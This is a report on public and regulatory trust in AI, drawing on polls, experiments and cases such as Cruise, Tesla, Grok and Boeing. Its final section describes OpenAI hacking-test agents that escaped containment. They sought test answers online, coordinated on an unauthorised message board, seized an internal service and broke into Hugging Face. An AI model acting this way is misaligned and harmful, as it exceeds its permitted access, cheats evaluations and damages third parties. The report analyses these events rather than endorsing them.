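Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin reports a change. It rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 9.9 in India and 4.7 in France, and fell by 1.4 points in the United States, 3.1 in Canada and 6.5 in Australia. Trust in Gemini rose in all 15. People outside the United States use largely the same chatbots, with the same faults, so if those faults were causing the American decline, trust should have fallen abroad too.

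Trust in ChatGPT rose by 4.6 points in Britain, although Laughlin describes the distrust as a problem of the English-speaking world. Local news, politics and fears about jobs seem more likely to have caused the American decline than the chatbots' mistakes. A less likely explanation is that other countries are at an earlier stage, in which case trust there could fall later. In Japan, the share of people using ChatGPT rose by more than 15 points in the year and trust rose too, much as American trust and use grew together until October 2025.

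The international data also allow a rare comparison between a system and its developer. In the United States, ChatGPT had net trust of 18.0, while its developer, OpenAI, had about 9. People may separate the tool from the company, as Knowles and Richards argue they should. Unfamiliarity could also explain part of the gap, since 44% of Americans had no opinion of OpenAI.

### Surveys before and after an incident

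On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Surveys by the American motoring organisation AAA show how trust differed before and after this single violation. In late 2017, 63% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The figure was 73% in April 2018 and still 71% in January 2019.

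This looks like a sudden drop in trust that lasted at least nine months. But the figure was 78% in early 2017, so the crash may only have reversed a recent improvement. A driver also died in a Tesla using the Autopilot system five days after the Uber crash, and AAA's surveys can't separate the effects of the two accidents. AAA also didn't survey the same drivers each time, whereas Eiser and his colleagues followed the same people through the Chernobyl accident.

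On 21 July 2026, OpenAI made a disclosure about a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most of the long-running surveys cannot be used to measure its effect. Pew's interviews ended on 28 June, and Morning Consult's published figures run only to early May. Gallup's article gives no field dates, but Semafor had reported the results by 29 July. A national survey normally takes longer than eight days to conduct and analyse, so Gallup's interviews almost certainly came before the disclosure.

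The most similar questions asked before and after the disclosure were about the speed of AI development. In a YouGov poll on 9–11 May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. In a YouGov poll on 25–27 July, four days after the disclosure, the figures were 63%, 24% and 2%. The eight-point drop in the first figure may not mean that worry fell, because the May figures add up to 100% while the July figures leave out 11% of respondents, presumably people who were unsure. Among the July respondents who gave one of the three answers, the shares were 71%, 27% and 2%, the same as in May.

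The disclosure had no visible effect within a week on opinion about the pace of AI development. But the polls could have missed a change of three or four points, and many people may not yet have heard the news. People who already thought AI was moving too fast also had no way to express more alarm. The question didn't measure trust in OpenAI, which could have fallen without changing the answers.

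By September, polls were finding more worry about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of 18–21 September, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared the next day. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) also found that Americans had grown more pessimistic as they used AI more. After two months, however, it is hard to attribute the change to the July disclosure alone. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings about the technology, which could have raised concern even without the disclosure.

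According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% and 44%). The rise could have happened at any point in those three years. Because it occurred among liberals but not conservatives, it is less likely to have been a shared reaction to a single incident.

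Other autumn polls asked better questions, but only once, so they can't show whether trust rose or fell. In September, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked Britons whether AI companies could control their models and stop hackers from using them. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked Americans about the companies' leaders. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In December 2025, YouGov had found 77% concerned that AI could threaten humanity. Because these two results come from different pollsters, the lower figure doesn't establish that worry fell during 2026.

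The Annenberg survey could support a much better test. Its second round ended on 19 July, two days before the disclosure, so if Annenberg interviews the same people again, it will have a recent baseline for each of them. Of the 1,320 respondents in that round, 1,241 had also taken part in the first. The design can detect rapid change. Between the two rounds, opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country stayed about the same. However, the questions do not cover trust in AI companies, so a third round would show only whether the disclosure changed people's expectations and their support for regulation.

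Individuals' answers about AI's impact in the two Annenberg rounds had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some people therefore became more hopeful and others less so, although part of the variation comes from inconsistency in how people answer surveys.

### Using AI more without trusting it more

Repeated surveys show that Americans use AI much more than they did two years ago. Morning Consult found that the share who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used AI personally fell from 51% to 38%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50%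 in November 2024.

The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports on two Quinnipiac polls that measured both use and trust. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people who use AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who use it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. Despite the article's title, trust in AI's information hardly changed. About 21% thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time, and 76% only sometimes or hardly ever.

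The people who use AI and the people who doubt it are often different, so these figures don't prove that any individual trusts AI less and uses it more. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. If light users become heavy users while non-users become more hostile, use will rise and average trust will fall without anyone relying on a system they have stopped trusting.

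The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found that 52% of adults had used AI for work or study by December 2025, and only 34% had high confidence in it. The share of non-users who gave lack of trust as a reason for not using AI had doubled in a year. This may be partly because people who had simply not got round to trying AI were becoming users, so those who distrusted it would have made up a larger share of the remaining non-users even if their number had stayed the same.

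Some people rely on AI more than their stated opinions suggest. A Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults, published in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), found that 58% (apparently of daily users) had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Morning Consult's president, Kyle Dropp, said that people were using AI for decisions about health, money and law but that "trust hasn't caught up to usage".

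One explanation is that people will use a product whose maker they distrust because they trust themselves to catch its mistakes. When Laughlin compared net trust in different groups to use AI responsibly, respondents gave themselves +16, their families +7 and AI companies −14. Their confidence in catching mistakes may be misplaced, since people in the experiments often failed to notice wrong answers unless somebody pointed them out.

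In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people using AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March 2026 to 16% in June and July, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Daily use fell in every age group, so students' summer holidays can't fully explain the drop. Yet respondents had not become more pessimistic about AI's impact. Two surveys aren't enough to establish the cause of the reported drop. Growth in use may have paused for reasons unrelated to trust, or people may have been less willing to describe what they were doing as using AI.

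### What programmers say and do

Programmers are a harder test of the link between experience and trust, because they use AI heavily and soon learn whether its code works. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them each year. The share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. The share who used the tools or planned to still rose, from 76% to 84%.

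Net trust among programmers fell by 25 points in a year, from +12 to −13. Their most common complaint in 2025, shared by two thirds of them, was about answers that are almost right. We would expect this pattern if many small failures gradually eroded trust, but two yearly readings can't confirm it. The fall may also reflect newer users who were already sceptical and took up the tools because their employers expected it, or a correction among programmers who had trusted the tools too much before using them every day.

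Records from Anthropic seem to show the opposite. In February 2026 the company published data on Claude Code, its tool that writes and runs software. By default, the tool asks permission before actions such as editing a file, but users can let it proceed automatically. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. In the December 2025 YouGov poll, by contrast, 68% of people said they wouldn't let AI act without specific approval.

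The two results concern different people, since few members of the public have used an AI agent hundreds of times. Anthropic's figures also leave out anyone who lost trust and stopped using the tool. If 20 of 100 new users approve everything from the start, and 50 of the other 80 quit after bad experiences, the share of remaining users who approve everything rises from 20% to 40%, although none of them has changed their behaviour.

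Automatic approval can also reflect a change in how people supervise a tool, not just greater trust in it. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than new ones, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They seem to have let the tool work and stepped in when they saw it going wrong, instead of approving each step in advance. A programmer who does this may have learned when to watch the tool without coming to think it more accurate. That would be calibrated trust if the programmer can still spot the errors that matter and undo them.

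### Uninstalling ChatGPT

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon, and some users called for a boycott. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. Downloads of Claude, Anthropic's rival app, rose by about half that day.

People who deleted the app in protest were reacting to a decision by OpenAI, not to a sudden decline in ChatGPT's answers, so the episode is a better example of a perceived integrity violation than of a competence violation. Its timing also fits a threshold event, though some of the people who left may already have distrusted OpenAI.

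The percentage may make the loss of users sound larger than it was. If one user in 1,000 deletes an app on an ordinary day, a 295% increase raises that to about four in 1,000. The figure also covers only a single day and doesn't show how many people reinstalled the app the following week.

Later surveys suggest that any lasting effect on the wider public was small. In April, OpenAI's net trust was 2.2 points lower than a year earlier, while Perplexity and Meta AI had each lost at least five points. Views of AI in general hardly changed. In a mid-February YouGov poll, 45% of Americans expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on the economy and 16% expected a positive one. In its poll of 6–9 March, a week after the agreement, 47% expected negative effects on society and 16% expected positive ones, with similar results for the economy.

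None of this rules out a lasting loss among the people who left. They could be a tiny share of a national sample and still matter to OpenAI, particularly if they were paying customers. Records of cancelled subscriptions would be better evidence than uninstalls, because deleting an app takes seconds and people who delete it can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

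## Whether one failure lowers trust in other AI systems and companies

The boycott of ChatGPT in February 2026 helped a rival, Claude. But a failure can also hurt rivals, because people who see AI as a single kind of thing may respond to a scandal at one company by distrusting the rest.

Spillover of lost trust to other companies weakens the incentive to prevent failures. Suppose there are 20 AI companies of equal size, and a serious incident at one lowers trust in that company by 10 points and in each of the others by half a point. The other 19 lose a combined 9.5 points, so the company responsible bears only about half of the total loss and has too little reason to spend money on prevention. If customers switch to rivals instead, the company loses more than the industry as a whole does, and its incentive is stronger.

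In the opinion article *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, Trent (2026) argues that a loss of trust in one AI company already normally spreads to others, partly because headlines tend to blame "AI" and not the company involved. The experimental evidence is more mixed.

### Failed algorithms and failed officials

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people, mostly about errors in government services. In the first, 205 people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

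The gap was similar in a nationally representative sample (4.81 versus 4.30) and among people with a background in technology (5.30 versus 4.78). Each gap was about a third of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 60% of the time.

Longoni and colleagues think the gap exists because people see algorithms as all alike. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are, and this statistically accounted for most of the gap. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference. In another study, some participants read that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. They rated the second algorithm's chance of failure at 4.64, almost the same as the rating for a second person (4.45). Participants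 who had not read this rated the algorithm's chance of failure at 5.28.

However, nobody in these studies rated the second algorithm without first reading about a failure, so some participants may have expected algorithms to make more mistakes all along. The contractor result suggests that this expectation doesn't fully explain the findings, although the text came close to telling participants not to generalise.

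In a study that measured trust directly, people read about a failure in one police department and then rated their trust in a different department. They rated it 2.52 out of 7 if that department used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. The failure may not explain this gap, since many people may dislike the idea of police algorithms whether or not one has failed.

### Judging all AI systems by one

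In the first experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the comparison version, it followed normal procedure. Participants rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, from 1 to 7, and did the same for chatbot or human assistants in general. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general.

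| Assistant | Rating of the assistant (normal → misconduct) | Group | Rating of the group (normal → misconduct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2.63 → 4.53 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 → 3.93 |
| Human | 2.67 → 5.30 | Human assistants | 2.67 → 3.49 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 → 5.17 | AIs in general | 2.51 → 3.61 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 → 5.58 | Humans in general | 4.05 → 4.15 |

The first experiment found no detectable difference in spillover between chatbots and humans. In the second, Ezal's misconduct damaged opinions of AIs in general about 40% as much as it damaged opinions of Ezal, but had no detectable effect on opinions of humans in general.

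Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs more harshly than humans. Yet even after the misconduct, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to act immorally (3.61 against 4.15). Participants may simply have had less evidence about AIs. Everyone has dealt with thousands of people, so one more bad person barely changes their view of humans, just as a single failure hardly affects an experienced user's trust in the Beta model. If so, spillover should shrink as people get to know AI better.

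The experiments measured moral judgements immediately after a fictional story. They show that people generalise from one AI to others, but do not show whether people would stop using a rival's product a month later.

### Evidence that distrust does not spread

*For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes 21 studies by Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen, with nearly 12,000 participants. Some participants played online games for money, and others read about everyday situations such as lending something to a neighbour. After one person let them down, participants trusted the next person less. This loss was about twice as large as the gain in trust after a good experience.

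When the partners were algorithms, trust didn't fall, even after an algorithm had kept all of a player's money. Roberts's explanation is that people don't treat AI agents as one group, because they don't see dealing with them as social. This fits an economic experiment by Schwerter, in which good and bad experiences changed people's later willingness to trust others only when the experiences were social.

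The finding conflicts with Longoni's evidence that people see algorithms as alike, possibly because the studies involved different kinds of failure. An algorithm that keeps the money may just be following its settings, which could differ in the next algorithm, while a miscalculation of benefits suggests that the technology can't do the job. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Ezal's misconduct was deliberate and still affected opinions of other AIs.

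Research on AI assistants has found that distrust spreads only partly from one kind of task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the three-task experiment that *The Belief Update Gate* later reanalysed. If a person's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), a system gave confident wrong answers about either mathematics or trivia, and people's trust in it then differed between the two subjects. If people separate one system's tasks this much, we might expect them to separate different companies' systems even more.

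Some people generalise much further. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), as described by Biswas and colleagues, found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of respondents said that encountering a language model's false statements had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. One respondent, who had just seen an example of a false statement in the survey, wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

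### How people tell AI companies apart

Opinions of real companies have moved in different directions. Net trust in Gemini rose 6 points, while net trust in xAI fell 5.5 points. Seven of the ten brands that Laughlin covers lost trust over the year to April 2026. The average change was a fall of 1.4 points, and the typical brand's change differed from that average by 2.7 points, so factors specific to each brand mattered more than factors that affected them all. Even the shared fall may not be spillover, since news about layoffs could have hurt every brand at once.

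Other rankings also rate the companies differently. Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a reputation ranking of highly visible American brands. OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, while Anthropic's partisan gap was one point. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* gives the opposite order, with a reputation score of 58.3 for ChatGPT and 47.4 for Claude. The rankings may disagree because the Axios Harris poll covers companies and Morning Consult's covers products.

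Surveys of people's favourite AI product can't show whether a loss of trust in one product spreads to others. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* reports a YouGov survey in which the share of users who preferred Gemini rose by 6.8 points between February and July 2026, while ChatGPT's share fell by 5.9 points. Each person has only one favourite, so when one product's share falls, another's must rise, even if people have come to trust all of them less.

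The divergence between Gemini and xAI doesn't rule out spillover either. Gemini might have gained 8 points instead of 6 if trust in xAI had held up. That 2-point difference would be spillover, but it wouldn't appear in the surveys, which measure only what happened.

### How both findings can be true

People can hold one opinion of AI in general and another of each company. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 35–37% of each major platform's users said they trusted AI broadly, but respondents' pairwise comparisons of the platforms produced a consistent order. An incident could therefore reduce trust in AI as a whole without changing which company people trust most.

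People's general opinion of AI may matter less for products they know well. The same study found that challengers to the leading platforms had to earn trust through use. The Beta model shows how familiarity could limit spillover. Suppose someone's opinion of AI in general has the weight of ten experiences, eight good and two bad, and a scandal elsewhere changes it to seven good and three bad. Their trust in a product they have never used falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If they have used a product 90 times and it worked 81 times, their trust in it falls only from 0.89 to 0.88.

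Most people have no direct experience with most AI brands. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) shows that 44% of American adults had used ChatGPT by February 2026, 24% Gemini, 8% xAI's Grok and 6% Claude. Spillover should therefore be largest for the smaller brands, but surveys of net trust are poor at detecting it for them because many people have no opinion of these companies. Laughlin found that 80% of Americans had no opinion of xAI, compared with 47% for Gemini. Someone who becomes warier of every unfamiliar AI company may still answer "don't know", which leaves net trust unchanged.

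Spillover may also depend on whether people blame the technology or the people managing it. Longoni and colleagues compared reactions to scandals involving an algorithm, a person and a brand. Participants rated the likelihood that another of the same kind would fail at 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands, and they mostly attributed the brand's scandal to human decisions. If this applies to AI companies, a chatbot's dangerous answer would reduce trust in the whole field, while a broken promise would mainly reduce trust in the company that made it. The boycott of OpenAI fits this, since it helped a rival.

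Longoni and colleagues also cite research in which a brand suffered less when an algorithm caused harm than when a person did. Together, these results suggest that blaming its software could protect a company but harm others that sell AI.

The company's size may also matter. In earlier research on brands, a scandal hurt competitors more when the company was typical of its industry, so trouble with Burger King's beef could lower opinions of Wendy's. ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot, so a failure at OpenAI should lower trust in other AI companies more than a failure at xAI would.

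### A test with real companies

Researchers could recruit people who had never used an AI assistant and randomly assign each of them one company's product to use for a month. Random assignment matters because people who choose a product usually like it already. Some participants would then read an article about a failure at a second company, while the rest would read no article. Some versions of the article would blame the model, and others would blame the managers.

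Participants would all rate the company whose product they had used, the company that failed, and a third company they had never used. Trust should fall more in the unfamiliar third company than in the familiar one if familiarity limits spillover, and by about the same amount in both if people judge AI as one category. A second round of ratings a month later would show whether the loss lasted.

Studying real incidents could be a less expensive way to test for spillover. Morning Consult's daily polling could show whether trust in other AI companies falls in the week after an incident at one company. Comparing these companies with technology firms that don't sell AI would help to separate spillover from a general change in public mood.

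### How separate incidents could become a steady decline

Suppose each of the 20 companies in the earlier example has a serious incident every 20 months on average, so the industry has about one a month. If trust never recovered, a company with no incidents of its own would still lose about half a point of trust a month, or six points a year. Its managers would see gradual erosion and might look for a cause in their own product, even though sudden failures at other companies caused the entire decline.

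Evidence of spillover would be a decline in trust in companies that have had no incident. A fall in the industry's average trust would not prove spillover, because one company's loss also lowers the average. If one company in 20 lost 10 points each month, the average would drop by half a point a month even if trust in the others didn't change.

Recovery could hide the damage to other companies for years. If 20 companies had one incident a month between them, and each incident lowered trust in the others by half a point, an incident-free company could stay level by regaining half a point a month through ordinary good service. If the number of companies doubled to 40, and each was as safe as before, there would be two incidents a month. The incident-free company would then lose a point a month and regain only half of it, so trust in it would fall even though no company had become less reliable.

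## Case histories of regulators and legislators

Pollsters rarely ask regulators or legislators whether they trust a company, so their trust has to be inferred from how much they let the company do unsupervised. A permit lets the company run a service without approval for each use. A regulator shows more trust when it delegates inspections to the company's own staff. Officials who accept voluntary commitments let the company decide how it will behave. When they open an investigation, they have usually stopped trusting what the company says on at least one subject.

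The discretion a regulator gives a company is an indirect sign of trust. A regulator may distrust a company for years but lack the legal power to restrain it, or may restrain a company it trusts because the law requires it. Discretion is therefore more like reliance than trust, and it can continue after trust has fallen.

### Why governments act late and then quickly

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect what governments discuss. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

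A disaster draws attention to a problem, but a law also needs supporters and a draft. Birkland found that an organised community of scientists and engineers had proposals ready on earthquakes, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes. A disaster can also break a deadlock. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

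In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy stays almost unchanged for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short time, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. Officials can attend to only a few problems at once, and the people who run an established policy defend it. Votes, vetoes and court cases also make change difficult, so evidence can build up for years without much effect. Jones and Baumgartner later found a matching pattern in American federal budgets, with many tiny annual changes and more very large ones than a normal distribution would produce.

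The event just before a change may not be its main cause. Baumgartner and Jones traced the decline of American nuclear power to criticism that grew in the late 1960s and 1970s. Electricity companies had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The order of events can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose pressure for a law rises by one point a month and the legislature acts at 30 points. A scandal adds five points that never fade. A scandal in month 26 raises pressure to 31, and the law passes at once, four months earlier than it otherwise would have. A scandal in month 10 raises pressure only to 15 and seems to change nothing, but the law passes in month 25, five months early. The scandal in month 10 had the larger effect, yet a historian would be more likely to credit the one in month 26.

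### Cruise's permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed its officials the day after the crash ended when the taxi first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the whole video.

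Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024 the firm concluded that employees had meant to show the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The employees had also decided to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging. That November, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

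In an earlier crash, in August 2023, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation. Cruise agreed and kept its permits. The DMV suspended them after the October crash, which it believed Cruise had partly concealed. The difference suggests that the concealment contributed to the harsher response, but the October crash also caused much worse injuries.

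The DMV did not suspend the permits of Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, and in March 2024 another California regulator allowed Waymo to expand. Officials who inspect companies individually know more about how they differ than the public does, which may limit how far distrust of one company spreads to others. Cruise never recovered its driverless business in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

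### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. In May 2016, a man in Florida died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect.

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes at places where emergency vehicles had stopped. It widened the inquiry in June 2022. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation.

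When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. In at least 13 fatal ones, drivers had apparently misused the system in ways that Tesla could have foreseen. The agency seems to have acted because the evidence had grown strong enough, as no single crash explains the timing of the December 2023 recall. A formal decision can therefore come abruptly after a gradual loss of confidence.

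The recall also left Tesla with most of its discretion. Tesla kept Autopilot in the cars and sent them a software update that gave inattentive drivers more warnings. The day NHTSA closed the investigation, it announced another into whether the update was good enough, partly because cars that had received it had crashed.

The dispute was mainly about how well Autopilot kept drivers attentive, and NHTSA did not base its case for the recall on an accusation that Tesla had hidden a crash. This may be one reason the process was slower and gentler than at Cruise. The agencies' powers also differed. The DMV could suspend a permit, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA has to build a case that a defect exists.

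### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok publicly posted sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children. Journalists had already shown in August 2025 that xAI's image generator would produce nude images of celebrities, and American consumer groups had asked the Federal Trade Commission that month to investigate.

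Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. These governments had different laws and election dates, so their timing is hard to explain without the images.

Anyone on X could see what Grok was producing, so the company's response damaged trust more than concealment did. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying customers, which the British prime minister's office called insulting to victims. Officials could see the failure as an integrity violation even without a cover-up, because the company had chosen loose restrictions and its first remedy left the feature available to anyone who paid.

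In 2025 the British Parliament made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but the government had still not brought the offence into force by January 2026, when it announced that it would. Ofcom and the European Commission also acted under existing laws.

Some countries quickly restored access to Grok. Malaysia did so on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised safeguards. Indonesia made access conditional, saying it would block Grok again if the violations continued.

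### Boeing's delegated powers

Boeing is a useful comparison from outside AI because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew a specific form of trust from the company and later returned part of it. The FAA had long let Boeing employees perform some safety checks on its behalf. In early October 2018, Congress passed a law encouraging the agency to delegate more.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A flight-control program had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying. In December, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after many other countries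 had done so.

The FAA did not immediately take back Boeing's power to certify individual planes. In October 2019, the FAA complained that Boeing had withheld, for months, messages in which one of its pilots wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. In November, the FAA announced that its own inspectors would issue the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX. In January 2021, in a settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the MAX program.

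In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA had withdrawn this power for the MAX almost six years earlier, and in the meantime a panel had blown off a MAX in flight. The arrangement lets the FAA check Boeing's work regularly without issuing every certificate itself.

The table shows how much the apparent speed of each official reaction depends on where the story begins.

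| Case | Earlier warning | Action | Time since warning | Last event before the action | Time since that event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Fire-engine crash, August 2023 | Permits suspended | 10 weeks | DMV received the full video | 11 days |
| Tesla | Fatal crash, May 2016 | Recall | 7 years 7 months | None stands out | – |
| Grok | Complaint by consumer groups, August 2025 | First national block | 5 months | Images spread on X | About 2 weeks |
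| Boeing | First crash, October 2018 | American fleet grounded | 4½ months | Second crash | 3 days |

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the best-documented AI case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they reached it anyway, searched for answers to the test and broke into parts of Hugging Face. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

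Most of the dates in this table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start to leave messages for one another on an internal service |
| About 26 May | Agents gain internet access they should not have, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
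| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of the internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
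| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the full report |

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know who was behind it. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) then attributed the attack to its own models, including one it had not released, and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its help and, according to The Record, said he strongly believed the company had not acted maliciously.

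The public learned the rest in stages. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details and that OpenAI had promised a report without giving a date. Later that month, Hugging Face published a 23-page account and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post, according to another Fortune article (2026). On 5 August, two OpenAI employees told a security conference that the origins of the breach dated to 7 May, Fortune (2026) reported.

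The August report contained the most damaging information. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and the internet, and two alerts had followed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the report, called the breach a "warning shot" and said the leaders handling the 5 July incident had not known of the message board or understood its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

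The agents had also used Hugging Face without permission before July. On 13 May, one agent looking for a file tried a login credential that somebody had left exposed online. On 26 May, other agents used six such credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July breach.

### Failure, concealment and response at OpenAI

The breach itself was a competence violation. OpenAI failed to contain its models, and it resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. The repeated warnings make the failure look worse because, in the two-type model, a careful developer could easily miss one alert but is less likely to miss three signals in six weeks.

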